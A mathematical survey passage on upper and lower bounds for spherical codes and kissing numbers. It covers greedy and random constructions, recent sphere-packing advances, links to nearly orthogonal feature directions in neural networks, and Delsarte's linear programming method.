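# Linear programming bounds on spherical codes, from Delsarte to Kabatiansky–Levenshtein and the exact limit of the method

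## Spherical codes and near-orthogonal directions

A spherical code is a finite set of points on a sphere in n-dimensional space, with no two closer than a chosen angle. The central problem is to find the largest number of points such a set can have. An early case is to find how many billiard balls can touch another ball of the same size at once. *Kissing numbers* (Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin, 2015) traces this case to a 1694 dispute between Isaac Newton and David Gregory. *Small codes* (Balla, 2023) traces the general problem to the botanist Tammes, who was studying the pores on pollen grains in 1930.

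The exact maximum number of points is rarely known, so mathematicians bound it from below with constructions and existence proofs, and from above with other arguments. Since the 1970s the best general upper bounds in high dimensions have come from linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, which Philippe Delsarte first applied to codes. In 1978 Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein used the method to bound how fast this maximum can grow with the dimension. Their bound on the growth rate remained the best known until August 2026, when OpenAI published a lower one. Two months later Salmon (2026), in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, determined exactly how low a growth rate the method can prove.

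### Definitions

A vector x in n dimensions is a list of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ. It is a unit vector if the squares of those numbers add up to 1, which places it on the sphere of radius 1 around the origin. The inner product of two vectors is ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. For unit vectors it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

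A spherical code with threshold s, where −1 ≤ s < 1, is a finite set of unit vectors in which any two distinct vectors have inner product at most s. Equivalently, the angle between any two of them is at least arccos s, and the straight-line distance is at least √(2(1 − s)). *Asymptotic Bounds for Spherical Codes* (Manin and Marcolli, 2018) gives another equivalent condition, which is often the easiest to picture. A spherical cap is the set of all points on the sphere within a given angle of a centre. A finite set of points on the sphere is a code with threshold s exactly when the caps centred on its points, each with angle half of arccos s, do not overlap.

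A(n, s) is the largest size of a spherical code in n dimensions at threshold s. Raising s permits smaller angles, so A(n, s) never decreases as s grows. At s = 1/2 the minimum angle is 60 degrees. Two equal balls that touch a third ball of the same size do not overlap exactly when their centres are at least 60 degrees apart, as seen from the centre of the third. A(n, 1/2) is therefore the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping equal balls that can touch one ball of the same size. The survey by Boyvalenkov and colleagues lists six exact values: 2, 6, 12 and 24 in dimensions one to four, 240 in dimension eight and 196,560 in dimension 24. In dimension five it gives only a range, from 40 to 44.

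### Negative, zero and positive thresholds

The way A(n, s) depends on the dimension changes completely with the sign of s.

The first case is negative s, where every pair of vectors must form an obtuse angle. The squared length of the sum of all N vectors in the code is N, from the vectors' products with themselves, plus the inner products of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so it is at most N + N(N − 1)s. Since a squared length cannot be negative, N ≤ 1 + 1/|s|. At s = −0.1, for example, no more than 11 vectors fit in any dimension. When s lies between −1/n and 0, this bound is larger than the true maximum, which is n + 1, as Manin and Marcolli report from work by Rankin in 1955. The corners of a regular simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space) reach this maximum.

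At s = 0 the maximum rises to 2n. The n unit vectors along the coordinate axes and their negatives reach this size, since every pair is orthogonal or opposite and so no inner product is positive. These are the corners of the cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is the octahedron. Rankin proved that no larger code is possible, and *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (Cox, King and colleagues, 2020) includes a short proof that every code of this size is a rotated or reflected copy of the cross-polytope.

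For any fixed s above 0, however small, the number grows exponentially with the dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* (Oveis Gharan, 2025) proves this by choosing vectors at random. Each coordinate of m vectors is set independently to +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, which makes them all unit vectors. The inner product of any two is a sum of n independent terms, each equally likely to be +1/n or −1/n, so it averages zero and typically has size about 1/√n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that it falls outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair's inner product falls outside this range is less than m²e^(−nε²/2), which is at most 1 when m ≤ e^(nε²/4). Some choice of coordinates must therefore give m vectors whose pairwise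 inner products all lie within the range. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 72 billion vectors with every angle between 84 and 96 degrees, while at most 10,000 vectors in the same space can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

The natural measure of such growth is the exponent, the limit of (1/n) ln N as n grows, where N is the size in dimension n. A size with exponent r, measured in nats per dimension, grows like e^(rn). Many papers use base-two logarithms and so state exponents in bits, where 1 bit is 0.6931 nats. For example, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound on the kissing number, which Boyvalenkov and colleagues write as 2^(0.401n), has an exponent of 0.278 nats. *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Laarhoven, 2026) uses the upper limit instead, to avoid having to prove that the limit exists. This makes no difference for upper bounds.

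A threshold of zero or below has exponent 0, and the coin-tossing proof shows that a threshold ε > 0 has exponent at least ε²/4. The greedy bound, which comes from adding points until the caps around them cover the sphere, improves this to about ε²/2 for small ε.

The exponential growth for fixed positive s can disappear if s shrinks as n grows, so the change at zero is less abrupt than it looks. Balla proved that the maximum is still (2 + o(1))n whenever s is much smaller than n^(−2/3). The exponent −2/3 is optimal, because when s is on the order of n^(−2/3), an older construction by Sidelnikov gives on the order of n^(4/3) vectors for infinitely many n.

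### Nearly orthogonal directions

Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a neural network represent, also have reason to ask how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in n dimensions. At a given stage of its calculation, a network holds a list of n numbers, which is a vector in its activation space. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists n for many language models, including 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. A common hypothesis is that each property of the input, or feature, has its own direction in this space. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions when each feature was absent from most inputs. More than n directions cannot all be orthogonal to one another, but they can be nearly orthogonal.

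Features whose directions are not exactly orthogonal interfere with each other. Suppose that k features are present, each with strength 1, and the activation vector is the sum of their directions. The inner product of this vector with one feature's direction should be 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is not. Each other feature present adds an error equal to the inner product of the two directions, so if no inner product exceeds ε in absolute value, the total error is at most kε. A negative inner product causes as much error as a positive one of the same size, so the condition on the set has to be two-sided. The relevant quantity is the coherence, the largest absolute value of the inner product between distinct vectors of the set.

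A spherical code has to meet only the one-sided condition. It may contain a vector together with its exact opposite, whose inner product of −1 is below any threshold, while the coherence of such a pair is 1. But a simple step leads from one kind of set to the other. Take N unit vectors with coherence at most ε, where ε is below 1, and add the negative of each. No two of the resulting 2N vectors coincide, because that would need a pair of original vectors with inner product 1 or −1. The inner product of x and −y is −⟨x, y⟩, again at most ε, and that of x and −x is −1. The enlarged set is a spherical code with threshold ε, so 2N ≤ A(n, ε), or

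N ≤ A(n, ε)/2.

Bukh and Cox (2018), in *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes*, treat the two-sided problem in this form, as a search for codes whose points come in opposite pairs. The inequality is sometimes exact. At ε = 0 it gives N ≤ n, the limit on the number of orthogonal vectors. In eight dimensions, the 240 points of the best kissing arrangement form 120 opposite pairs, and taking one vector from each pair gives the largest possible set with coherence 1/2.

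The inequality need not be an equality. In the plane, the corners of a regular pentagon are a code of five points with 72 degrees between neighbours, but at most two directions can have coherence as low as cos 72°, although the inequality would allow 2.5. The inequality still turns every upper bound on spherical codes into one on nearly orthogonal sets, and the factor of two drops out of the exponent because (ln 2)/n tends to zero. A lower bound carries over only if its proof also controls negative inner products, as the coin-tossing proof does. Kainen and Kůrková, in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, state a two-sided lower bound of e^(nε²/2), but their proof reserves only one cap for each vector. A second cap is needed around the vector's negative, which halves the bound without changing the exponent. Whether the largest one-sided and two-sided sets always have the same exponent is a separate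 question, and Laarhoven, who encounters both at ε = 1/2, explicitly declines to equate them.

Kainen and Kůrková showed that a set with coherence below 1/n has at most n members, the same maximum as for orthogonal vectors. An inequality that Balla uses gives a quick proof. For a symmetric matrix of rank at most n, the square of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is at most n times the sum of the squares of all entries. This applies to the Gram matrix, the square table of inner products of the N vectors, because its rank is at most n. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and its other entries are at most ε in absolute value, so N² ≤ n(N + N(N − 1)ε²). For N = n + 1 this requires ε ≥ 1/n, and the corners of the simplex, whose inner products all equal −1/n, attain this bound.

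For a fixed positive threshold, the remaining questions are how large such a set can be and how much of the answer has been proved. For the kissing number in n dimensions, the greedy lower bound grows as e^(0.1438n), while the best upper bound that linear programming can give grows as e^(0.2749n), according to Salmon's calculation. In 1,000 dimensions, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 10^57, ignoring subexponential factors.

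### Exponents and particular dimensions

Those slower factors matter a good deal in a fixed dimension. An exponent of r means only that N = e^(rn + o(n)), where o(n) is any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. Factors of n⁵ and e^(√n) both leave the exponent unchanged, but in 768 dimensions e^(√n) is about a trillion.

Asymptotic exponents can give poor estimates in a fixed dimension. Putting n = 24 into e^(0.2749n) gives 733, but the kissing number in 24 dimensions is 196,560. This does not contradict the upper bound, which restricts only the growth rate as n tends to infinity. Estimates from lower bounds can also be far too small. The greedy exponent at s = 0.1 is 0.0050, and e^(0.0050n) is below 50 at n = 768, where the coordinate axes alone supply 768 orthogonal vectors. Luisto found a similar problem with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a set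 of points can be mapped into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving their distances. Applied directly, the lemma guarantees only 13 vectors in 768 dimensions at a threshold of about 1/3.

Better sets are easy to find in dimension 768. Luisto points out that the vector with all coordinates equal to 1/√768, and the one with the same coordinates but alternating signs, have inner products below 0.04 with every axis. In this dimension, these two vectors extend to a set of 768 mutually orthogonal vectors with coordinates ±1/√768. Adding the axes gives 1,536 vectors with coherence 0.036.

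A bound for one finite n has no such hidden factors, so it applies directly to a network of that width. The trace inequality is one such bound, and at n = 768 and coherence ε = 0.02 it allows at most 1,108 vectors. It gives no limit once ε reaches 1/√n, here 0.036, so larger coherences need other methods. Luisto tried the simplest, which divides the area of the sphere by the area of the caps reserved for each direction. In 768 dimensions at coherence 0.1, this gives an upper bound of 2.5 × 10^134. For exactly orthogonal directions, where the true maximum is 768, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10^116.

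## How many points can be placed: lower bounds since the 1950s

Dividing the area of the sphere by the area of a cap whose angular radius is half the code's minimum angle gives a poor upper bound on the size of the code. Doubling the cap's angular radius gives a lower bound on the maximum size, and nobody has yet proved a lower bound with a larger exponent.

### The greedy bound

Fix a threshold s between 0 and 1, and let θ = arccos s be the corresponding minimum angle. Choose any point on the sphere, then keep adding points that make an angle of at least θ with all the points chosen so far. This has to stop at some stage, because A(n, s) is finite. When it does, every point of the sphere lies within angle θ of a chosen point, as otherwise it could join the code. So the caps of angular radius θ around the chosen points cover the sphere. If one cap takes up a fraction p of the sphere's area,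 N caps cover at most a fraction Np, and it follows that

A(n, s) ≥ 1/p.

To estimate p, slice the cap into thin rings around its centre. The points at angle x from the centre form a sphere of one dimension fewer with radius sin x, so the area of the ring at x is proportional to sin^(n−2) x. The fraction p is therefore the integral of sin^(n−2) x from 0 to θ, divided by the same integral from 0 to π. Since cos x is at least cos θ throughout the cap, the first integral is at most

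(1/cos θ) ∫₀^θ sin^(n−2) x cos x dx = sin^(n−1) θ / ((n − 1) cos θ).

The second is close to √(2π/n) when n is large. This estimate gives away very little, as the asymptotic formula in Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018), *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, confirms:

1/p = (1 + o(1)) √(2πn) cos θ / sin^(n−1) θ.

Only the power of sin θ affects the exponent. Since sin θ = √(1 − s²), the greedy exponent is −½ ln(1 − s²), which is about s²/2 for small s. It equals 0.00503 at s = 0.1, 0.0323 at s = 0.25 and 0.1438 at s = 0.5.

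In 10,000 dimensions at s = 0.1, the greedy bound guarantees about 1.7 × 10^23 vectors. Under the two-sided condition it guarantees half as many, still far more than the 72 billion from the coin-tossing proof. The bound is weak in lower dimensions. At s = 0.1 and n = 768, it guarantees only about 360 vectors, fewer than the 768 unit vectors along the coordinate axes. For the kissing number in 24 dimensions, it gives about 183, while the true value is 196,560.

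Claude Chabauty found a form of this argument in 1953, Claude Shannon in 1959 and Aaron Wyner in 1965. Its counterpart for binary codes is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, also from the 1950s. A binary code is a set of strings of n bits in which any two differ in at least d positions. If V is the number of strings that differ from a given string in at most d − 1 positions, then a code to which no string can be added has at least 2^n/V members, because otherwise some string would differ from every member in at least d positions and could be added. Kim, Liu and Tran, in *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list–decodability*, give a single proof for both cases, since the argument needs only a notion of distance and volume.

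Every binary code is also a spherical code. Replacing the bits of an n-bit string by +1/√n and −1/√n gives a unit vector, and two strings that differ in d positions become vectors with inner product 1 − 2d/n. At s = 0.5, Salmon's figure for the Gilbert–Varshamov rate converts to 0.1308 nats per dimension, compared with 0.1438 on the whole sphere. At s = 0.1 the two rates are 0.00501 and 0.00503, so requiring coordinates of equal absolute value barely lowers the rate for nearly orthogonal vectors.

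### Random points, with and without deletion

Random points, after some deletions, also reach the greedy exponent. If N points are chosen independently and uniformly on the sphere, a given pair is too close with probability p, the same cap fraction as before, because the second point has to fall inside the cap around the first. The expected number of such pairs is N(N − 1)p/2. For N = 1/p this is less than N/2, so deleting one point from each pair that is too close leaves more than N/2 points on average. Some choice of points must leave at least the average number, so a code of size at least 1/(2p) exists. This is half the greedy bound, so the exponent is the same.

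With a smaller starting set of N = 0.01/p points, bad pairs force the removal of at most 0.5% of the points on average, and the exponent stays the same. The argument also works for nearly orthogonal sets, where the chance that a pair is bad is 2p instead of p.

If no point may be deleted, the exponent is halved. The expected number of bad pairs is below one only when N is less than about √(2/p), for the same reason that a group of 23 people is likely to contain two with the same birthday. A better analysis of the same random draw would not remove this loss. The events "this pair is too close" are pairwise independent, even for two pairs that share a point, so the variance of the number of bad pairs is no larger than its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that no pair is bad is at most 1 divided by the mean. Once N exceeds 1/√p by an exponential factor, almost every draw therefore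 contains a bad pair.

The exponent without deletion is therefore −¼ ln(1 − s²), or about s²/4, which agrees with the coin-tossing proof. In 10,000 dimensions at s = 0.1, the lower bound is about 6 × 10^11 points without deletion and 8 × 10^22 with it.

### Larger spherical codes by polynomial factors

The greedy argument ignores how the caps overlap, and all the later gains come from taking the overlaps into account. Consider a graph whose vertices are a large finite set of points, with an edge between two points if the angle between them is less than θ. A code is then an independent set, meaning a set of vertices with no edges between them. If each vertex has at most Δ neighbours, greedy selection finds an independent set containing at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 1) of the vertices. If few of a vertex's neighbours are neighbours of one another, the guaranteed fraction rises to order (ln Δ)/Δ.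 In coding problems Δ is typically exponential in n, so the gain, a factor of order ln Δ, is linear in n.

In 2004 Jiang and Vardy improved the Gilbert–Varshamov bound for binary codes this way, in *Asymptotic Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound on the Size of Binary Codes*, and asked whether the same could be done for spherical codes. Their condition of sparse neighbourhoods also holds on the sphere. Nearly all of a cap's area lies close to its rim, so two random points in the cap each have inner product about s with its centre. The remaining components of the two points are almost orthogonal, so the inner product of the points is about s². This is less than s, so the points are usually not neighbours.

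Jenssen and colleagues first obtained the linear factor for spherical codes, using a model from statistical physics instead of a graph. They scatter points over the sphere at random, λ on average, and accept the outcome only if it is a code. The expected size of an accepted code is a lower bound on A(n, s). To estimate it, they pick a random direction v and consider T, the set of points in the cap of radius θ around v that are at least θ away from every code point outside the cap.

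The proof uses two formulas for the expected size: λ times the probability that the cap around v is empty, and 1/p times the expected number of code points in the cap. The first is large when T is small and the second when T is large, so at least one is large whatever the typical size of T. Balancing them yields a code larger than the greedy bound by a factor of n ln((1 + s)/√(1 + 2s)).

In *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues (2021) kept the model but estimated the number of points around v more directly. Their factor simplifies to ½ n ln(1 + s). For the kissing number, this is 3.442 times the factor from the 2018 paper. The advantage grows as s shrinks, because the older constant falls like s²/2 and the newer one like s/2.

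Kim and colleagues used the graph argument to recover the 2018 result, replacing the sphere with a finite set of points. They thought such a method probably could not reach the 2021 constant. Two years later, Campos, Jenssen and colleagues (2023) went well beyond that constant in *A new lower bound for sphere packing*, using a finite set of points and a new theorem about graphs.

They used a much finer set of candidate points. Since the gain is ln Δ, more points give a larger factor, as long as the neighbourhoods stay sparse enough for the theorem that supplies the independent set. Shearer's classical theorem concerns graphs without triangles. In sphere packing, it works best when the number of points per unit volume is at most exponential in n. Campos and colleagues proved that an independent set of about (ln Δ)/Δ of the vertices exists whenever no two vertices share more than Δ/(2 ln Δ)^7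 neighbours. This permits sets with n^(cn) points per unit volume for some constant c > 0, for which ln Δ is about ½ n ln n.

The construction scatters points at random, then discards those that have too many neighbours or share too many neighbours with another point. It then builds the independent set in small rounds. Each round picks a few vertices at random, removes them and their neighbours from the graph, and adds edges so that the remaining vertices keep roughly equal numbers of neighbours. The resulting code exceeds the greedy bound by a factor of ½ n ln n at every fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

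| Result | Factor over 1/p | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenssen and colleagues | n ln((1 + s)/√(1 + 2s)) | 0.0041n | 0.0204n | 0.0589n |
| Gil Fernández and colleagues | ½ n ln(1 + s) | 0.0477n | 0.1116n | 0.2027n |
| Campos and colleagues | ½ n ln n | ½ n ln n | ½ n ln n | ½ n ln n |

All three factors hold only up to a correction that vanishes as n tends to infinity, so they guarantee nothing in a particular dimension. At s = 0.1, the 2018 factor does not exceed 1 until n passes 240. The factors grow no faster than a polynomial in n, so they do not change the exponent. For n = 1,000, the largest of the three is about 3,450, while the upper and lower bounds on the kissing number differ by a factor of 10^57.

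### Sphere packings

The best-known recent progress is on a different problem, sphere packing, where the goal is to fill as large a fraction of n-dimensional space as possible with non-overlapping equal balls. The greedy argument applies here too. If no further ball fits into a packing, balls of twice the radius around the same centres cover all of space, so the density is at least 2^(−n). In 1947 Rogers improved this bound by a factor proportional to n. For decades afterwards, researchers mostly improved the constant, which Venkatesh eventually raised to 65,963. Campos and colleagues then used the same method as for spherical codes to reach ½ n ln n · 2^(−n).

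Klartag (2025), in *Lattice packing of spheres in high dimensions using a stochastically evolving ellipsoid*, raised the factor to cn² for some constant c > 0. The centres in this packing form a lattice, a regular grid closed under addition and subtraction. The proof starts with a random lattice and a ball around the origin that contains no other lattice point, then lets the ball deform at random into an ellipsoid. Whenever the surface meets a lattice point, a constraint keeps that point on the surface. Each constraint also keeps the point's negative there and uses up one of the ellipsoid's n(n + 1)/2 free parameters. The motion can therefore continue until n(n + 1) lattice points lie on the surface. Rogers's ellipsoid depended on only n lattice points.

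Klartag showed that an ellipsoid can have cn² times the volume per lattice point and still contain no lattice point except the origin. A linear map then turns the ellipsoid into a ball, and balls of half that radius around the points of the transformed lattice form the packing. The argument proves that such a lattice exists but doesn't identify one. According to *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)* (2026), nobody knows an explicit lattice packing denser than 2^(−n) in large dimensions.

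Two papers have since added a factor of ln ln n to the bound. Abuya, Gargava and Zhao (2026), in *Stochastically evolving ellipsoids with symmetries*, used lattices with a rotational symmetry, so that one constraint keeps a family of lattice points on the ellipsoid's surface. The language model GPT-5.5 Pro found the proof, which covers an infinite but sparse sequence of dimensions. In October, Gargava, Gröbner and Simkin (2026), in *A cyclotomic gluing construction for lattice sphere packings*, extended the bound to every sufficiently large dimension by combining several such symmetries in one lattice. The extended bound is now the best general lower bound for packings of any kind.

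These lattice methods do not help with spherical codes. Jenssen and colleagues saw no way to adapt them to kissing numbers, and converting a packing directly into a kissing arrangement gives far too few balls. In a packing of balls of radius r with density D, a randomly placed ball of radius 2r contains 2^n D centres on average. Any two of these centres are at least 2r apart and both lie within 2r of the middle of the large ball, so they are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from there. The packing therefore gives a kissing arrangement of about 2^n D balls. For Klartag's packing this number is only cn², while the greedy bound gives exponentially many.

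The conversion would become useful if packings were exponentially denser than 2^(−n). Salvatore Torquato and Frank Stillinger conjectured densities of about 2^(−0.7787n), which would raise the exponent of the kissing number from 0.1438 to 0.1534. They describe a disordered packing by the statistics of the distances between pairs of its balls, and assume that in high dimensions any such statistics satisfying two basic positivity conditions belong to a real packing.

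Vanoni, Guo and Torquato (2026), in *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound*, found statistics that satisfy both conditions at densities up to about 2^(−0.6044n), which is also the lowest upper bound that linear programming can prove. This makes the conjecture more interesting but adds little support for it, because no one has proved the step from statistics to actual packings. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier prediction by the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi that disordered packings reach a density of only n ln n · 2^(−n), twice what Campos and colleagues proved. For lattices, Venkatesh has conjectured that no exponential gain is possible.

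### The exponent in 2026

It is not known whether the greedy exponent is the best possible for spherical codes. A result in coding theory is a reason not to assume that it is. In 1982, Tsfasman, Vlăduţ and Zink used algebraic curves to build codes over large enough alphabets that beat the Gilbert–Varshamov rate, which had seemed just as natural a limit. Nobody has beaten that rate for binary codes or the greedy exponent for spherical codes.

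The new lower bounds from 2026 are more modest. For linear codes, where the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword, *Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear Codes and Quantum Codes* (2026) improved the Gilbert–Varshamov bound by a factor of order √n in January. *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) raised this factor to order n in November. Also in November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) extended a 48-dimensional arrangement of 52,416,000 touching balls to higher dimensions. This set records in 13 dimensions, which do not affect the growth rate.

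OpenAI's mathematical results this year do not appear to have improved the lower bounds either. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, the entries on sphere packing and codes concern upper bounds. OpenAI posted a much larger collection of manuscripts on 6 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 103 groups of these results, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and none is about lower bounds for spherical codes, sphere packings or the Gilbert–Varshamov problem. The guide is a selection, so it could have left out a relevant result. But Salmon's comparison of the known bounds, dated a week after the release, still gives the greedy exponent, under Shannon's name, as the achievable rate at all six thresholds it covers, from 0.1 to 0.95.

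## Delsarte's linear programming method, 1972–1977

An upper bound has to hold for every code, so its proof can use only properties that all codes share. For example, the squared length of the sum of a code's vectors is never negative, which gave the bound for negative thresholds. In 1972, Philippe Delsarte, who worked at the Philips research laboratories, found a sequence of inequalities of this kind for binary codes. Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel proved the corresponding inequalities for the sphere in *Spherical Codes and Designs* (1977).

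### Binary codes

Let C be a binary code of N codewords, each n bits long, any two of which differ in at least d positions. For any string w of n bits, let the sign of a codeword u be +1 if the number of positions where both u and w have a 1 is even, and −1 otherwise. The square of the sum of these N signs cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives one term for each ordered pair of codewords u and v, equal to the product of their signs. This product is +1 if u and v differ in an even number of the positions where w has a 1, and −1 otherwise.

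Now add up these squares over all strings w with exactly k ones. What a pair u, v contributes to the total depends only on the number i of positions in which u and v differ. It is a polynomial in i of degree k, the Krawtchouk polynomial K_k(i). The first three are K₀(i) = 1, K₁(i) = n − 2i and K₂(i) = n(n − 1)/2 − 2ni + 2i². Every binary code therefore satisfies

Σ K_k(i) ≥ 0 for k = 0, 1, …, n,

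where the sum runs over all N² ordered pairs of codewords, including each codeword paired with itself.

The inequality was already known for linear codes. The signs of a linear code add up to N if w shares an even number of ones with every codeword, and to 0 otherwise. The left side is then N² times the number of strings w of the first kind, so it cannot be negative. Delsarte's theorem matters because it also covers nonlinear codes. According to Sloane's *An Introduction to Association Schemes and Coding Theory*, McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch discovered the inequality for binary codes independently.

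The case k = 1 already gives a useful bound. The N pairs of a codeword with itself contribute n each, and the other N(N − 1) pairs contribute at most n − 2d each. If 2d is greater than n, then N ≤ 2d/(2d − n), an older result called the Plotkin bound. For example, a set of seven-bit strings in which every two differ in at least four positions can have at most 8 members. The all-zero string and the seven cyclic shifts of 0010111 form such a set of 8.

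Delsarte combined the inequalities for several values of k to derive three more of the classical bounds on codes, which until then had separate proofs. McEliece and colleagues used the inequalities in computer calculations to improve the known bounds for many short codes.

Delsarte's own theorem was more general. It applies to association schemes, which statisticians had introduced for designing experiments. An association scheme sorts the pairs of points in a finite set into classes so that, for any two points, the number of third points that form pairs of given classes with them depends only on the class of the original pair. Binary strings form a scheme if the class of a pair is the number of positions in which its two strings differ. The sphere has infinitely many points, but its pairs have the same kind of regularity, with the inner product as the class.

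### Gegenbauer polynomials

On the sphere, the Gegenbauer polynomials take the place of the Krawtchouk polynomials. There is one sequence for each dimension n. P_k(t) has degree k and satisfies P_k(1) = 1, and any two members of the sequence are orthogonal in the sense that

∫₋₁¹ P_j(t) P_k(t) (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2) dt = 0 for j ≠ k.

Up to a constant factor, the weight (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2) is the probability density of the inner product of two random points on the sphere. Orthogonality therefore means that P_j P_k averages to zero over random pairs of points when j ≠ k. Since P_0 is constant, taking j = 0 shows that each P_k with k ≥ 1 also averages to zero.

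The first four polynomials are

P₀ = 1, P₁ = t, P₂ = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1), P₃ = ((n + 2)t³ − 3t)/(n − 1),

and the recurrence (k + n − 2)P_{k+1} = (2k + n − 2)tP_k − kP_{k−1} produces the rest. In the plane, P_k(cos θ) is simply cos kθ. In three dimensions they are the Legendre polynomials of classical physics.

Every polynomial f has exactly one expansion f = f₀P₀ + f₁P₁ + … + f_dP_d. Its leading term is easy to find by hand. Since all the other terms average zero, f₀ is the average of f(t) over random pairs. Odd powers of t average zero, while t², t⁴ and t⁶ average

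1/n, 3/(n(n + 2)) and 15/(n(n + 2)(n + 4)).

### Sums over all pairs of points

The spherical form of Delsarte's inequality is that, for every finite set C of unit vectors and every k,

Σ P_k(⟨x, y⟩) ≥ 0,

where x and y each run over all of C. For k = 1 the left side is the squared length of the sum of the vectors. For k = 2 the inequality means that ⟨x, y⟩² averages at least 1/n over all N² pairs, which is the trace inequality for the Gram matrix in another form.

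The plane shows why the inequality holds for every k. If two points lie at angles α and β, then P_k of their inner product is

cos k(α − β) = cos kα cos kβ + sin kα sin kβ.

Summing over all pairs gives the square of the sum of the cosines plus the square of the sum of the sines, and neither square can be negative.

In higher dimensions, spherical harmonics replace cos kα and sin kα. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial in the coordinates x₁, …, xₙ, considered only on the sphere. All its terms have degree k, and its second derivatives with respect to the n coordinates add up to zero. In three dimensions, x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² are harmonics of degree two. The harmonics of degree k form a vector space of some finite dimension m, which is 2 in the plane and 2k + 1 in three dimensions. Choose a basis S₁, …, S_m of this space that is orthonormal, so that the product of two different members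 averages 0 over the sphere and the square of each member averages 1. The addition formula is then

P_k(⟨x, y⟩) = (1/m) (S₁(x)S₁(y) + … + S_m(x)S_m(y)).

Most of this formula follows from symmetry. The sum in brackets is the same for every orthonormal basis, and rotating or reflecting the sphere turns one orthonormal basis into another. Applying the same rotation or reflection to both x and y therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so it depends only on t = ⟨x, y⟩. It is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. Harmonics of different degrees are orthogonal on the sphere, so the polynomials for different k are orthogonal too, and up to scale only the Gegenbauer polynomials have this property. Setting x = y gives the scale, because the sum becomes S₁(x)² + … + S_m(x)², which is constant and averages m, so it equals m.

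With the addition formula, as Pfender and Ziegler (2004) show in *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs*, the inequality takes one line. Summing over all pairs in C gives

Σ P_k(⟨x, y⟩) = (1/m) [(Σ S₁(x))² + … + (Σ S_m(x))²] ≥ 0.

The sum is zero exactly when every harmonic of degree k adds up to zero over the code. If this holds for all k from 1 to τ, then any polynomial of degree at most τ has the same average over the code as over the whole sphere. Delsarte and colleagues named such sets spherical designs of strength τ. For example, the 12 vertices of the icosahedron have strength 5.

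The same calculation with a real weight u_x on each point x shows that Σ u_x u_y P_k(⟨x, y⟩) is never negative, which means the matrix with entries P_k(⟨x, y⟩) is positive semidefinite. Isaac Schoenberg had proved this in 1942, together with a converse. If f is continuous and the matrix with entries f(⟨x, y⟩) is positive semidefinite for every finite set of points on the sphere, then f is a combination of the P_k with non-negative coefficients.

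Delsarte's method needs only the unweighted sum over pairs of points to be non-negative, so Schoenberg's converse does not quite show that the method uses every available function. Pfender's *Improved Delsarte Bounds for Spherical Codes in Small Dimensions* gives examples that meet this weaker condition but are not combinations of Gegenbauer polynomials and non-negative functions. For any angle β below 90 degrees, one such function assigns a pair of points +1 if they are less than β apart, −1 if one is within β/2 of the point opposite the other, and 0 otherwise. Its sum over any finite set is at least zero. These particular functions did not significantly improve the known bounds.

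### Delsarte's theorem

Suppose that a polynomial f = f₀P₀ + f₁P₁ + … + f_dP_d has f₀ > 0 and f_k ≥ 0 for all k ≥ 1, and that f(t) ≤ 0 for every t between −1 and s. Then

A(n, s) ≤ f(1)/f₀.

To prove this, take a code with N points and threshold s, and add up f(⟨x, y⟩) over all N² ordered pairs. The constant term of the expansion contributes f₀N², and the other terms contribute at least zero by the inequality for the P_k, so the total is at least f₀N². The N pairs with x = y contribute f(1) each, and every other pair has an inner product between −1 and s, where f is never positive, so the total is at most N f(1). Therefore f₀N² ≤ N f(1), and dividing by f₀N gives N ≤ f(1)/f₀.

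A polynomial that satisfies these conditions is called a test polynomial. For a code to reach the bound, both estimates in the proof must be exact. This means that f vanishes at every inner product between distinct points of the code and that, for each k ≥ 1 with f_k > 0, the sum of P_k over all pairs is zero.

Delsarte and colleagues stated the theorem for an arbitrary set of permitted inner products, which need not fill the interval from −1 to s. The function f has to be non-positive only on this set, so restricting the set further leaves more freedom in choosing f, which can lower the bound. The two-sided condition on nearly orthogonal vectors is one such restriction.

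### The linear program and its dual

Multiplying f by a positive constant does not change the bound, so one can set f₀ = 1. The bound is then f(1) = 1 + f₁ + … + f_d. Finding the best test polynomial of degree d means choosing non-negative numbers f₁, …, f_d that make this sum as small as possible, subject to

1 + f₁P₁(t) + … + f_dP_d(t) ≤ 0 for every t from −1 to s.

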